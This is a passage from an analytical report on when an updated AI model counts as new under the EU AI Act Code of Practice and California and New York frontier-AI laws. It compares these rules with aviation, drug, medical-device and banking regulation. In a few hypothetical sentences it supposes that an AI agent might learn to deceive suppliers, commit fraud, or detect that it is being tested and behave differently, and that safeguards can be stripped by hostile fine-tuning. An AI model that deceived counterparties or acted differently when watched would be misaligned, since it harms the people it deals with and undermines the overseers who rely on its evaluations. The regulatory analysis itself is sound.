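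Because small changes can also add up, a signatory must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, again based on a full assessment. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, or if the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month.

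### Similarly safe or safer models

Appendix 2 of the Code spares providers some work when a model closely resembles an older one, called the safe reference model. A model can serve as the reference if the provider has fully assessed it under the Code, found its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its report, or if it reached the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. In both cases the provider must know enough about the reference model's design and behaviour and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

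A newer model counts as similarly safe or safer for a particular systemic risk if it meets three conditions. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen than with the reference model. The newer model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference in features such as architecture, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

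For such a model, the provider does not have to bring in independent external evaluators or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk identified, the six-month update is not required either. The provider must still assess the model before release.

Comparing a new model with a reference model is a sensible way to avoid testing near-copies from scratch, but it has weaknesses. A reference model from before July 2025 may never have had an assessment that meets the Code's standards. Providers might also use each new version as the reference for the next, so that small changes add up. If each version scored half a point higher than the last, which the provider treated as negligible, the newest version would score five points higher than the first after ten steps.

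Appendix 2 doesn't expressly prohibit such a chain, but it requires a wide safety margin for measurement errors. The comparison fails if the provider has reasonable grounds to believe the risk has materially increased. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

### When an outsider changes the model

The Commission treats changes by other companies differently. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25.

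| Who trains the model further | Extra compute | Share of the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original provider | 3 × 10^25 | One half | Same model; its existing duties continue |
| An outsider | 3 × 10^25 | One half | The outsider becomes the provider of the modified model |
| An outsider | 1 × 10^25 | One sixth | The outsider normally has no duties as a model provider |
| An outsider who can't know or estimate the original figure | 1 × 10^25 | Unknown | The outsider becomes the provider of the modified model |

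The last row follows from a fallback rule. If the outsider cannot be expected to know the original's training compute, and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That threshold is 10^25 for models with systemic risk and 10^23 for other general-purpose models, so the limits are about 3.3 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^22. In this example, not knowing the original figure makes the limit six times lower, so the outsider has a strong reason to ask the provider for it or try to estimate it.

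An outsider that becomes a provider by modifying a model has only limited general duties. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the outsider must document only its changes and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the guidelines presume that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The outsider must then notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

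A modification using 3 × 10^25 operations creates a new provider if an outside party makes it, but doesn't even create a new model if the original provider does. The Commission explains that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large outside modification will change the risks, so somebody else has to assess them. When the original provider makes the change itself, it already has a continuing duty to assess the risks.

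If an outside developer trains a model from scratch using slightly more than 1 × 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Using the same amount of compute to modify a frontier model would probably give the developer a far more capable product, but under the rule it would normally have no duties as a model provider.

Compute is also a poor measure of some dangerous changes, because a company can strip a model of its safeguards with very little training. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that such a change significantly affected systemic risk. More often, the original provider will have to assess this risk. Under the Code, its evaluations must match the abilities of relevant malicious actors, and if it relies on safeguards in deciding to release the model, it must check how well they withstand attacks such as hostile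 fine-tuning.

The guidelines also don't specify how to treat a series of modifications. If a model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, two outside developers could modify it one after the other, using 1.5 × 10^25 operations each. Each would use less than a third of the compute used to train the model they started from, but together they would add half as much compute as the original provider used.

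It can even be unclear who counts as the modifier. If the software firm fine-tunes the model through the developer's interface, it supplies the data but never holds the weights. The Commission would decide case by case, and considers control over the weights a potentially important factor. That factor would often make the developer the modifier, in which case the fine-tuned version would still be the same model.

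### Models released before August 2025

The same-model rule also affects when the EU's duties begin. Under Article 111(3), providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines apply this extension to these models "throughout their entire lifecycle", which the Commission defines to include every later version from the same pretraining run.

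Suppose two rivals each release a leading model in October 2026. The first company gave a model from May 2025 another year of reinforcement learning and a new name, while the second pretrained a new one. Even if the models are equally capable, only the second company has to comply at once. A company could therefore postpone its duties by improving an old pretrained model for as long as possible, although a signatory might apply the Code to the new version anyway.

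Under the Act, a significant design change ends a high-risk AI system's exemption, but Article 111(3) sets no such condition on the extension for models. A court might still disagree with the Commission about what counts as the same model. Recital 97 refers to modifying or fine-tuning models "into new models" and does not limit this to changes by outsiders. On that reading, a provider could also create a new model by changing its own enough, and the extension would not cover the new model.

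A company that modifies another developer's model probably can't rely on the original's release date. If it modified a 2024 model in 2026 using more than a third of the original training compute, it would be placing its own modified model on the market for the first time, after the cut-off date.

The extension expires in less than nine months. Until then, outsiders may struggle to tell which models benefit from it, since developers don't have to announce which products share a pretraining run, though the AI Office can ask them.

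Even in August 2027, the guidelines will not require the provider of one of these older models to retrain it or make it "unlearn" data if the provider can't undo past actions, lacks information about the training data, or would face a disproportionate burden in retrieving that information. The provider must disclose and justify such gaps.

### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

AGORA's copy of SB 53 does not define a "new" or "substantially modified" model. New York's amended act uses the same terms, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and does not define them either.

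In both California and New York, large developers must set their own test for when a model is "substantially modified enough" to require a report and explain it in their frameworks, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. Smaller frontier developers must also interpret the phrase, but they don't need a framework and so don't have to write down a test.

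A court could decide that an update was a substantial modification even if the test in the developer's framework classed it as minor, because the duty to publish a report is in a separate provision. The developer would reply that the legislature told it to decide this, and it would have a good argument if it had published a reasonable test and followed it. If it had ignored its own test, it could have violated both the duty to publish a report and the duty to comply with its framework.

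SB 53's rule for counting compute mentions "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to a "preceding foundation model". Both examples are forms of training, which suggests that adding a tool is not a modification. The word "preceding" also implies that further training produces a different foundation model, whereas under the Commission's rule the model would remain the same one.

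Later training counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, so an update can also take a model over it. The updated version would then need a transparency report even if it behaved much like its predecessor.

### What companies wrote

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU Code, and treats the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as one document. It does not give a test for when a model is "substantially modified". Its section on updating reports applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act and differs from Measure 7.6 in several respects.

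| | EU Code, Measure 7.6 | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| New tools or more computing power in use | Given as examples of changes that may require an update | Not among the examples |
| New integrations | Material changes in integration into any AI systems | Integration into OpenAI's own systems, if it materially increases risk |
| Every six months, for the most capable models | Send the AI Office an updated report | Determine whether to update the report |
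| Exception for unchanged models | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not "materially changed" |

The published document is a summary of the one OpenAI uses for the Code, so the full version may follow the Code more closely. For California, however, the published document is the framework itself. The closest it comes to a general test is a passage saying that OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for instance when it releases an updated model, to decide whether a report needs updating. California's attorney general could argue that this doesn't explain how OpenAI identifies a substantial modification. The argument will be stronger in New York, which requires more detail.

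Google has not written a separate document for compliance. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind promises ways to detect dangerous capabilities "throughout the model lifecycle". A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says the new edition makes it easier to understand when and how the company reassesses new versions.

When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, it also called for a federal law that would require developers to update their system cards "if models are substantially modified". It did not suggest a definition of substantial modification.

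Anthropic had used a more precise test before. The October 2024 version of its voluntary policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. A model qualified if its performance gain was equivalent to using four times as much "effective compute", a measure that also reflects better training methods. It also qualified if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. A regulator could check this test more easily than a promise to update reports as appropriate.

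### A point release in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, describes a coding model that combines the strengths of GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2. The model got its own card, although OpenAI relied partly on safeguards already in place for its Codex products. It was also the first model that the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, even though the version number had only moved from 5.2 to 5.3.

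The card soon led to a dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the protections against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's framework required at that level. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra protections are needed only when a model has high cyber capability and can also act autonomously for long periods, which it believed this model could not do.

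The dispute was about safeguards, and neither side argued about whether GPT-5.3-Codex was a new model or a modified one. But it shows why the duty to report on updates matters. OpenAI's report on this version disclosed the higher risk level and the company's interpretation of the framework, which outsiders could then challenge. If OpenAI had treated the release as a minor update covered by an older report, outsiders would have had much less information.

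### Three kinds of update

The differences between the rules are clearest when the developer of the purchasing agent's model updates it in different ways.

| Update by the developer | New model under the Commission's rule? | Full reassessment under the Code? | New report in California and New York? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | No | Yes, if the model changes materially | Yes, if the modification is substantial |
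| New tools, same weights | No | Yes, if the model's affordances change materially | Probably not |
| Continual learning | No | Yes, once the changes become material | Unclear |

Reinforcement learning is the easiest case, because all the rules recognise it as a way of changing a model. It is harder to decide how much of it makes a model new. The length of a training run can be a poor guide, since a short run might teach the agent to deceive suppliers while a long one might improve only its writing style. The Code focuses on what the model can do and tends to do. The US statutes do not specify whether "substantially" refers to compute, capabilities or risk.

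When a model gains new tools, it matters who adds them. If the developer connects the model to a payment tool, the Code may require it to finish a full assessment first. If the software firm adds the tool, the developer has to act only once it becomes aware of a material change in how others use or integrate the model. The software firm has used no training compute, so it cannot meet the one-third test, however powerful the tool is. In California and New York, a developer could argue that a model with the same weights is the same version. The state's best reply would be that, read literally, both laws might treat a model's tools as part of the "model".

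In continual learning, a model's parameters keep changing while people use it, for example through nightly training on that day's negotiations. The Code requires providers to assess deliberate changes before release, but no company could complete a full assessment every night. A provider could instead assess in advance how far the model might change, state the limits in its justification, and run automated tests to check that the model stays within them. Article 43(4) of the Act expressly permits something similar for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn, because changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The rules for general-purpose models have no equivalent provision.

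Whether an updated model counts as new also depends on which earlier version it is compared with. If a model's score on a test of hacking skill rises by 0.1 points a night, each version barely differs from the last, but after 200 nights the score has risen by 20 points. Under the Code, the provider has to ask whether the justification in its latest Model Report still holds, so the combined effect of gradual changes matters. Neither US statute specifies which version to use, so a developer that always compared a model with the previous day's version might never find a substantial modification, unless its framework committed it to a fixed starting point.

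An agent can also learn without changing any parameters, by keeping written notes on which suppliers give way under pressure and rereading those notes before each negotiation. Its behaviour might change as much as if it had been trained on the same deals. If the software firm stores the notes, the developer may never see them.

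## How do aviation and medicine choose what to approve?

Aviation regulators approve a design, while medicines regulators approve a product for a stated use. Both have long had to decide what counts as one product and when a changed version needs a new review. In both fields, a company usually needs official approval before it sells the product, which none of the three AI laws requires for a general-purpose or frontier model. In both fields, people have also died because of interactions between things that had each passed their own tests.

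### Designs, factories and airlines

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation in the United States. As the FAA (1997) explained in a proposed rule, the "products" it certifies are aircraft, engines and propellers. Each needs a type certificate, which approves a design.

Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, describes two further approvals. A production certificate allows a manufacturer to build the design, once the FAA has reviewed its factories and quality controls. Every finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design. Airlines need a separate certificate to operate. Under the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), more of these companies must also have an organised way of finding and reducing hazards, which is a duty on the company rather than on any one design.

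An engine is the closest counterpart to an AI model. Its maker gets it certified and may sell it to several aircraft manufacturers, each of which must also show that the engine is safe as installed in its aircraft. If AI law worked this way, the developer would assess the model behind the purchasing agent, and the software firm would assess the model again together with the payment tool. The EU requires a second assessment of this kind only for high-risk systems.

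When a design has a feature that the existing standards don't cover, the FAA can write "special conditions" for that design. Elias notes that it increasingly does so for automation and electronic flight controls. A 2026 FAA proposal would update the standards for large aircraft so that fewer designs need such conditions.

### How parts fail together

A manufacturer of large aircraft must carry out a system safety assessment, a structured search for risks in the aircraft's systems. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires the manufacturer to evaluate these systems "separately and in relation to other systems". The worse a failure's effect, the rarer the failure must be. The figures below come from the FAA's accompanying guidance.

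| Effect of the failure | Required rarity | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injuries to a few passengers | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic, meaning several deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable, and never from a single failure | 1 in 1 billion |

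Suppose a flight control has a main unit and a backup, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10

That is well within the limit for a catastrophe. But suppose the backup can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours. On average it will then be broken about 0.5% of the time, so the chance of losing both units becomes

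10^-5 × 0.005 = 5 × 10^-8

This is 50 times the limit. The 2024 rule deals with such hidden failures directly. For example, if it would take two failures to cause a catastrophe, the combined probability of the hidden ones must not exceed 1 in 1,000.

These calculations would be hard to repeat for AI agents. Engineers can use tests and service records to estimate how often a valve fails, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often an agent misjudges a supplier who is trying to deceive it. The errors of two copies of a model also aren't independent. If the software firm used a second copy to check the first one's payments, an invoice that fooled one might well fool the other, so multiplying their error rates would make the arrangement look much safer than it was.

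A system safety assessment also covers only one aircraft. When aircraft from different manufacturers fly near each other, safety depends on air traffic control and on equipment that regulators require to meet a common standard. For example, airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which exchanges signals with the TCAS on the other aircraft so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

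The TCAS standard covers only part of the problem, because crews must also know when to obey the system's instructions. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, a controller told a Russian airliner's crew to descend while their TCAS instructed them to climb. The crew followed the controller and collided with a cargo jet that was descending on its own TCAS's instructions, killing 71 people. International rules now make clear that crews should follow TCAS. The agents that bargain over steel have no common protocol for avoiding harm, and the EU Code mentions such protocols only as an optional safeguard.

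### When a modified aircraft must meet current standards

Manufacturers rarely design an airliner from scratch. When the FAA (2000) introduced the current approach to modified designs, it cited a trend towards fewer completely new products and more with "multiple changes to previously approved designs".

A manufacturer needs a new type certificate only if it changes an aircraft's design, weight, power or thrust so much that the aircraft requires an almost entirely new compliance check, according to *Changes requiring a new type certificate* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. Otherwise, the manufacturer can apply to amend the existing certificate. The changed product rule, in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, then determines which safety standards apply.

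By default, "the change and areas affected by the change" must meet the standards in force on the date of the application. The manufacturer may use older standards in three situations:

- the FAA finds that the change is not significant
- the FAA finds that the change does not affect a particular part or system
- meeting the current standard would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety.

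A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification are no longer valid.

The FAA must also judge each change "in context with all previous relevant design changes". The agency explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) that small changes had been accumulating into significant differences from the original product. California and New York have no equivalent rule for a frontier model that changes a little every night. Aviation applications also expire. An application to change a large aircraft lasts five years, after which the manufacturer must reapply or accept the standards in force on a later date.

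However, the FAA also explained that the rule is meant to evaluate a change and its effect on the product, not to certify the whole product again. The evaluation therefore depends on identifying how far a change's effects extend through the aircraft, and Boeing and the FAA both missed an important effect in the 737 MAX.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 first received its certificate in 1967. Boeing applied to add the MAX to that certificate in June 2012, and the FAA issued the amended certificate in March 2017. The size and position of the MAX's new engines affected how the aircraft handled. Boeing therefore added MCAS, a software function, to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS could push the nose down without any action by the pilots.

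A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that the crashes killed 346 people and that investigators suspected MCAS had acted on readings from a single faulty sensor. The FAA's own review (2021) listed two safety issues that fit this account. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the system could reset and push the nose down repeatedly.

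The FAA asked an international team to examine how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified for an amended certificate, and the guidance gave them little reason to question it. In the team's view, the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) concentrated on large structural changes and did not treat changes in software or the crew's role as substantial.

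The sensor is the clearest example of what the rule missed. It was the same as on the previous generation of 737 and none of the changes affected it, so it was neither a "change" nor an "area affected by the change", even though MCAS depended on it. The team recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change", which would have included the sensor.

The assessment of MCAS was also fragmented. Many of Boeing's certification documents were revisions of documents for the older 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. Boeing had designed MCAS for high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds, where it acted much more aggressively, but did not add this change to the preliminary safety assessment. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft operating manual for crews. As a result, the FAA board responsible for pilot training did not fully know about MCAS.

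The FAA had delegated much of the work to a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing. The FAA office that oversaw this unit had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The review team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

Assessing the whole aircraft would not have been enough without realistic assumptions about pilots. Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that a pilot who felt strong forces on the controls would correct them immediately, but the crews in the two crashes did not respond that way. The team therefore counted the crew as part of the aircraft system.

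An AI agent's assessment could become outdated in the same way. Suppose the software firm tests its purchasing agent with a spending limit of $1,000 and later raises the limit to $1 million. The model's developer might see nothing to reassess because the model hasn't changed, and the software firm might check only the new payment settings. An existing weakness in the model, such as a tendency to believe forged invoices, would now matter far more, but neither company would have examined it when the limit was raised.

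### What Congress changed, and what it did not

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 115 of the bill text (U.S. Congress, 2020) would require manufacturers amending a large aircraft's certificate to assess how each significant change affects the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times. They would have to update the assessment after later significant changes.

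Section 117 required the FAA to revise the changed product process so that it evaluates changes "from an integrated whole aircraft system perspective". Congress gave the agency two years to begin and three to finish. The FAA also had to consider whether certain features, such as a new flight control system, should rule out an amended certificate, and whether a certificate should eventually become too old to amend.

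An international group led by the FAA responded in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022) by proposing to judge whether a change is significant "at the product level" and to examine its effects on other systems. The group decided against a fixed age limit, as did the research organisation MITRE in a separate cost-benefit study. MITRE preferred to identify the most safety-critical standards and limit how far manufacturers could negotiate over them. The group's members could not agree whether to abolish the exception for standards that are impractical to meet.

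The three-year deadline passed in December 2023. As of 17 August 2026, the changed product rule still referred to "the change and areas affected by the change" and did not include the words "at the product level". The FAA can also change its practice through guidance. Its 2024 rule on system safety assessments makes those assessments more consistent across an aircraft, but the rule came largely from advisory work done between the 1990s and 2010. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), a more direct response to the crashes, proposed that manufacturers of large aircraft disclose safety-critical information to the agency and keep it up to date.

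### Approving a drug for a stated use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for the conditions of use described on its label, including the disease, dose and patients. It therefore approves a substance for a particular use. For example, the FDA approved sildenafil as Viagra for erectile dysfunction in 1998. When Pfizer wanted to sell the same substance for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, it had to run new trials, and the FDA approved that use in 2005 under the name Revatio.

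A company needs fresh approval for a new use or a major manufacturing change, but it can make minor manufacturing changes and describe them in an annual report. Doctors may prescribe a drug for uses that the FDA has not approved, but the company generally may not promote those uses.

Monitoring continues after approval because trials miss rare harms. If none of n patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n. After a trial of 3,000 people with no cases, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 cases among a million patients. Companies must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning of them, and the FDA can require further studies or restrict how a drug is sold.

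The same arithmetic applies to the purchasing agent. If it commits no fraud in 3,000 test negotiations, it might still commit fraud 1,000 times in a million real ones. The figure could be higher if real suppliers behave differently from those in the test, or if the model can detect that it is being tested.

### Drugs taken together

Patients often take several drugs from different companies, so a company must study how its drug interacts with others. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, sets out the steps in its guideline *Drug Interaction Studies* (2024). Researchers first test in the laboratory which enzymes break the drug down and whether the drug blocks or stimulates any enzymes. If they find a potential problem, they usually give volunteers the drug together with an "index" drug whose effect on the relevant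 enzyme is well known. The results determine the warnings and doses on the label.

A simple formula shows why one enzyme can matter so much. If a share f of a drug's elimination depends on an enzyme, and a second drug blocks that enzyme completely, the patient's exposure to the first drug rises by a factor of

R = 1 / (1 − f)

If the enzyme handles half of the elimination, exposure doubles. If it handles 90%, exposure rises tenfold.

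The allergy drug terfenadine, sold as Seldane, for example, could disturb the heart's rhythm, sometimes fatally, when taken with the antifungal drug ketoconazole. An enzyme normally converted nearly all of the terfenadine into another active substance before it reached the bloodstream, but ketoconazole blocked this enzyme, so terfenadine built up. Most people who took terfenadine alone did not have this problem. The FDA added warnings, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug from the US market in 1998, after a safer substitute became available.

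Companies could not test every combination, because 1,500 drugs form more than 1.1 million pairs and some patients take three or more. Testing with index drugs is manageable because many drugs share a small number of enzymes. An AI developer could similarly test its model against a few standard opponents, such as an agent that lies, one that copies its competitors' prices and one that runs on the same model. This would be far cheaper than testing against every supplier's agent. But rival models, unlike human enzymes, change within months, and researchers have not identified a similarly short list of ways in which agents affect one another.

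US law also recognises "combination products", which join different kinds of medical product, such as a drug and a device in a prefilled syringe. The FDA chooses which of its centres will lead the review based on which component provides the most important part of the treatment. A pill that contains two drugs falls under a different rule, which requires each drug to contribute to the effect. The purchasing agent resembles a combination product, because one company has deliberately joined a model to a payment tool. Its interaction with a supplier's agent is more like the interaction between two drugs that a patient happens to take on the same day.

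### Software that changes after approval

In the US, many medical devices need only a "510(k)" clearance, for which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The riskiest need full premarket approval. The maker of a cleared device must submit a new application if it makes a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under FDA guidance from 2017, the maker should compare new software with the version that the agency last cleared, so it cannot avoid a new application by splitting a large change into small releases.

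But each cleared device can serve as the comparison for the next, so differences can still build up over generations. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one artificial hip back through 95 earlier devices. The FDA had cleared the hip without a clinical trial, and its maker recalled it in 2010 after many patients needed further surgery. The EU Code's comparisons with a "safe reference model" could go wrong in a similar way.

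Software that learns from new data could need a new submission after every significant update. The FDA's predetermined change control plan addresses this by letting a maker carry out what Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* calls "preapproved modifications". The maker submits the plan as part of its original application, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* notes that plans are available for 510(k) clearance, full premarket approval and "de novo" authorisation, a route for new types of device.

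The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) points out that a change outside the plan can still require a new submission.

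Suppose a company sells software that looks for lung tumours in scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on scans from new hospitals, provided that each version finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. The company can sell any version that meets both conditions without another submission. If it wants the software to look for heart disease as well, it has to return to the FDA.

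Medical devices increasingly exchange data with other companies' equipment. The FDA recommends that makers test these connections and consider what would happen if the other equipment failed or sent bad data. A maker still applies for approval of its own device, not the hospital's whole network.

### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

| Field | Unit | Trigger for fresh approval | How companies examine interactions |
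|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The design of an aircraft, engine or propeller | A design change, with a new type certificate only for the most extensive | A safety assessment within each aircraft, and common standards between aircraft |
| Drugs | A substance for a stated use | A new use or a major manufacturing change | Laboratory tests, then studies with representative drugs |
| Devices with software | A device for an intended use | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an approved plan covers it | Tests of connections to other equipment |

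The device rules depend on knowing what the software is for. If a company says its program is meant to find lung tumours, the FDA can ask whether it still does so after retraining. A general-purpose model may write poetry, screen invoices and negotiate over steel, and no single test could show that it remains safe and effective for everything. A change control plan could still set limits on particular dangers, for instance by requiring full reassessment if the model's score on a test of hacking skill rose above a fixed level. But the plan would offer little protection against dangers that nobody had thought to measure.

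In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubt that FDA-style approval would work for frontier AI if lawmakers simply copied it. The product is hard to define, its possible harms are deeply uncertain and may spread beyond the user, and several companies share the work of building and using it. They do not reject approval altogether, and they expect better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to help with some of these difficulties.

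Aviation may offer a better way to handle generality. A type certificate comes with operating limits, such as a maximum weight and speed, within which the manufacturer has shown that the aircraft is safe. It does not specify which routes the aircraft will fly or what it will carry. A regulator could similarly approve a model for use within limits on its tools, spending and unsupervised running time, and require a new assessment from any company that wanted to exceed them. Safety within such limits would be harder to show for a model. An aircraft's behaviour usually changes fairly smoothly as its speed or weight increases, so tests near the limits reveal a lot about how it behaves within them, but a model can behave well in a thousand negotiations and then badly in the next because of a slightly different sentence.

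Approval also depends on the regulator being able to withdraw it. After the second MAX crash, the worldwide fleet stayed on the ground for 20 months until the FAA approved changes to the design and to pilot training. A developer that offers a model only through its own interface could switch it off even faster than regulators grounded the MAX. But if it has released the model's weights for anyone to download, neither the developer nor a regulator can recall the copies.

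## How do finance and nuclear safety assess risks between units?

Banking and nuclear regulators also began by assessing one unit at a time, a bank or a reactor. The 2008 financial crisis and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan then each struck many units at once. Regulators in both fields have since developed ways to measure some of the risks that units share or pass to one another, but AI laws do not yet include such methods.

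### One bank at a time

A bank supervisor licenses each bank, examines its lending and makes it fund part of its assets with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. This "microprudential" supervision still makes up most of a supervisor's work. In August 2026, for example, two US regulators told their examiners to focus on each bank's material financial risks (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*).

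The approach is flawed because a step that is prudent for one bank can cause further losses when many banks take it at once. Suppose ten banks each own €100 billion of similar assets and hold €5 billion of capital, exactly the 5% they are required to keep. If the assets lose 1% of their value, each bank has €4 billion of capital left, which supports only €80 billion of assets, so it sells €19 billion worth and repays debt. Together the banks are selling €190 billion of similar assets. If this pushes prices down by 2%, each bank loses another €1.6 billion on its remaining assets and has to sell again.

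Something like this happened in 2008, when banks that held similar mortgage securities tried to sell them at the same time. Many banks had also bought loss protection from one insurer, AIG. Each could regard itself as covered, but they all depended on AIG, which the US government had to rescue that September with an initial loan of $85 billion.

Governments responded with "macroprudential" tools, which target the financial system as a whole. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) lists three: capital buffers that rise during booms, stricter rules for the most important institutions, and "living wills", or plans for winding down a failing bank. Governments also set up bodies to monitor risks across the system, such as the US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, named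 the first global systemically important banks in November 2011 (FSB, *2025 list of global systemically important banks*, 2025).

### How a bank gets its systemic score

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, wrote the method for choosing these banks. The Committee deliberately based it on how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. The unit assessed is the whole corporate group, including subsidiaries. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out 13 indicators in five categories, with each category worth 20% of the score.

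| Category | Indicators and their weights |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country (10% each) |
| Interconnectedness | Assets held against other financial institutions, liabilities to them, and securities the bank has issued (6.67% each) |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients and payments processed (6.67% each); underwriting and trading volume (3.33% each) |
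| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets, and securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) |

For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a large sample of banks and multiply by 10,000:

score = (bank's amount ÷ total for the sample) × 10,000

A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures therefore scores 300 for size. Suppose it also scores 350 for cross-border activity, 200 for interconnectedness, 250 for substitutability and 150 for complexity. Its overall score is the average, 250. Any bank that scores above 130 goes on the list, and its "bucket" determines how much extra capital it needs as a share of its risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are).

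| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks on the November 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |

The bank in the example would be in bucket 2, so with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets it would need another €15 billion of capital. The same 29 banks were on the list in 2026 as in 2025, but BNP Paribas moved up to bucket 3 and Japan's MUFG moved down to bucket 1, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (*2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布*, 2026). Supervisors can also add a bank whose score is below the cutoff, though the Basel Committee expects them to override the scores only in exceptional cases.

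The interconnectedness category adds up how much a bank lends to and borrows from other financial institutions, without identifying them. A bank that has lent €50 billion to a hundred sound institutions gets the same lending score as one that has lent it all to a single weak one. The scores are also relative, so correcting one bank's data changes every bank's score, as the Basel Committee warns. If all the banks in the sample doubled their lending to one another, no bank's interconnectedness score would change, even though the system would probably be more fragile.

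The ranking has also missed important banks. In March 2023, US authorities invoked an exception for systemic risk to protect all the depositors of Silicon Valley Bank, which had never been on the list. That same month, Credit Suisse, which was on the list, needed a state-backed takeover by UBS. The scores are useful for deciding which banks should hold more capital, but they were not designed to predict how a crisis would spread.

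### Designating firms or regulating activities

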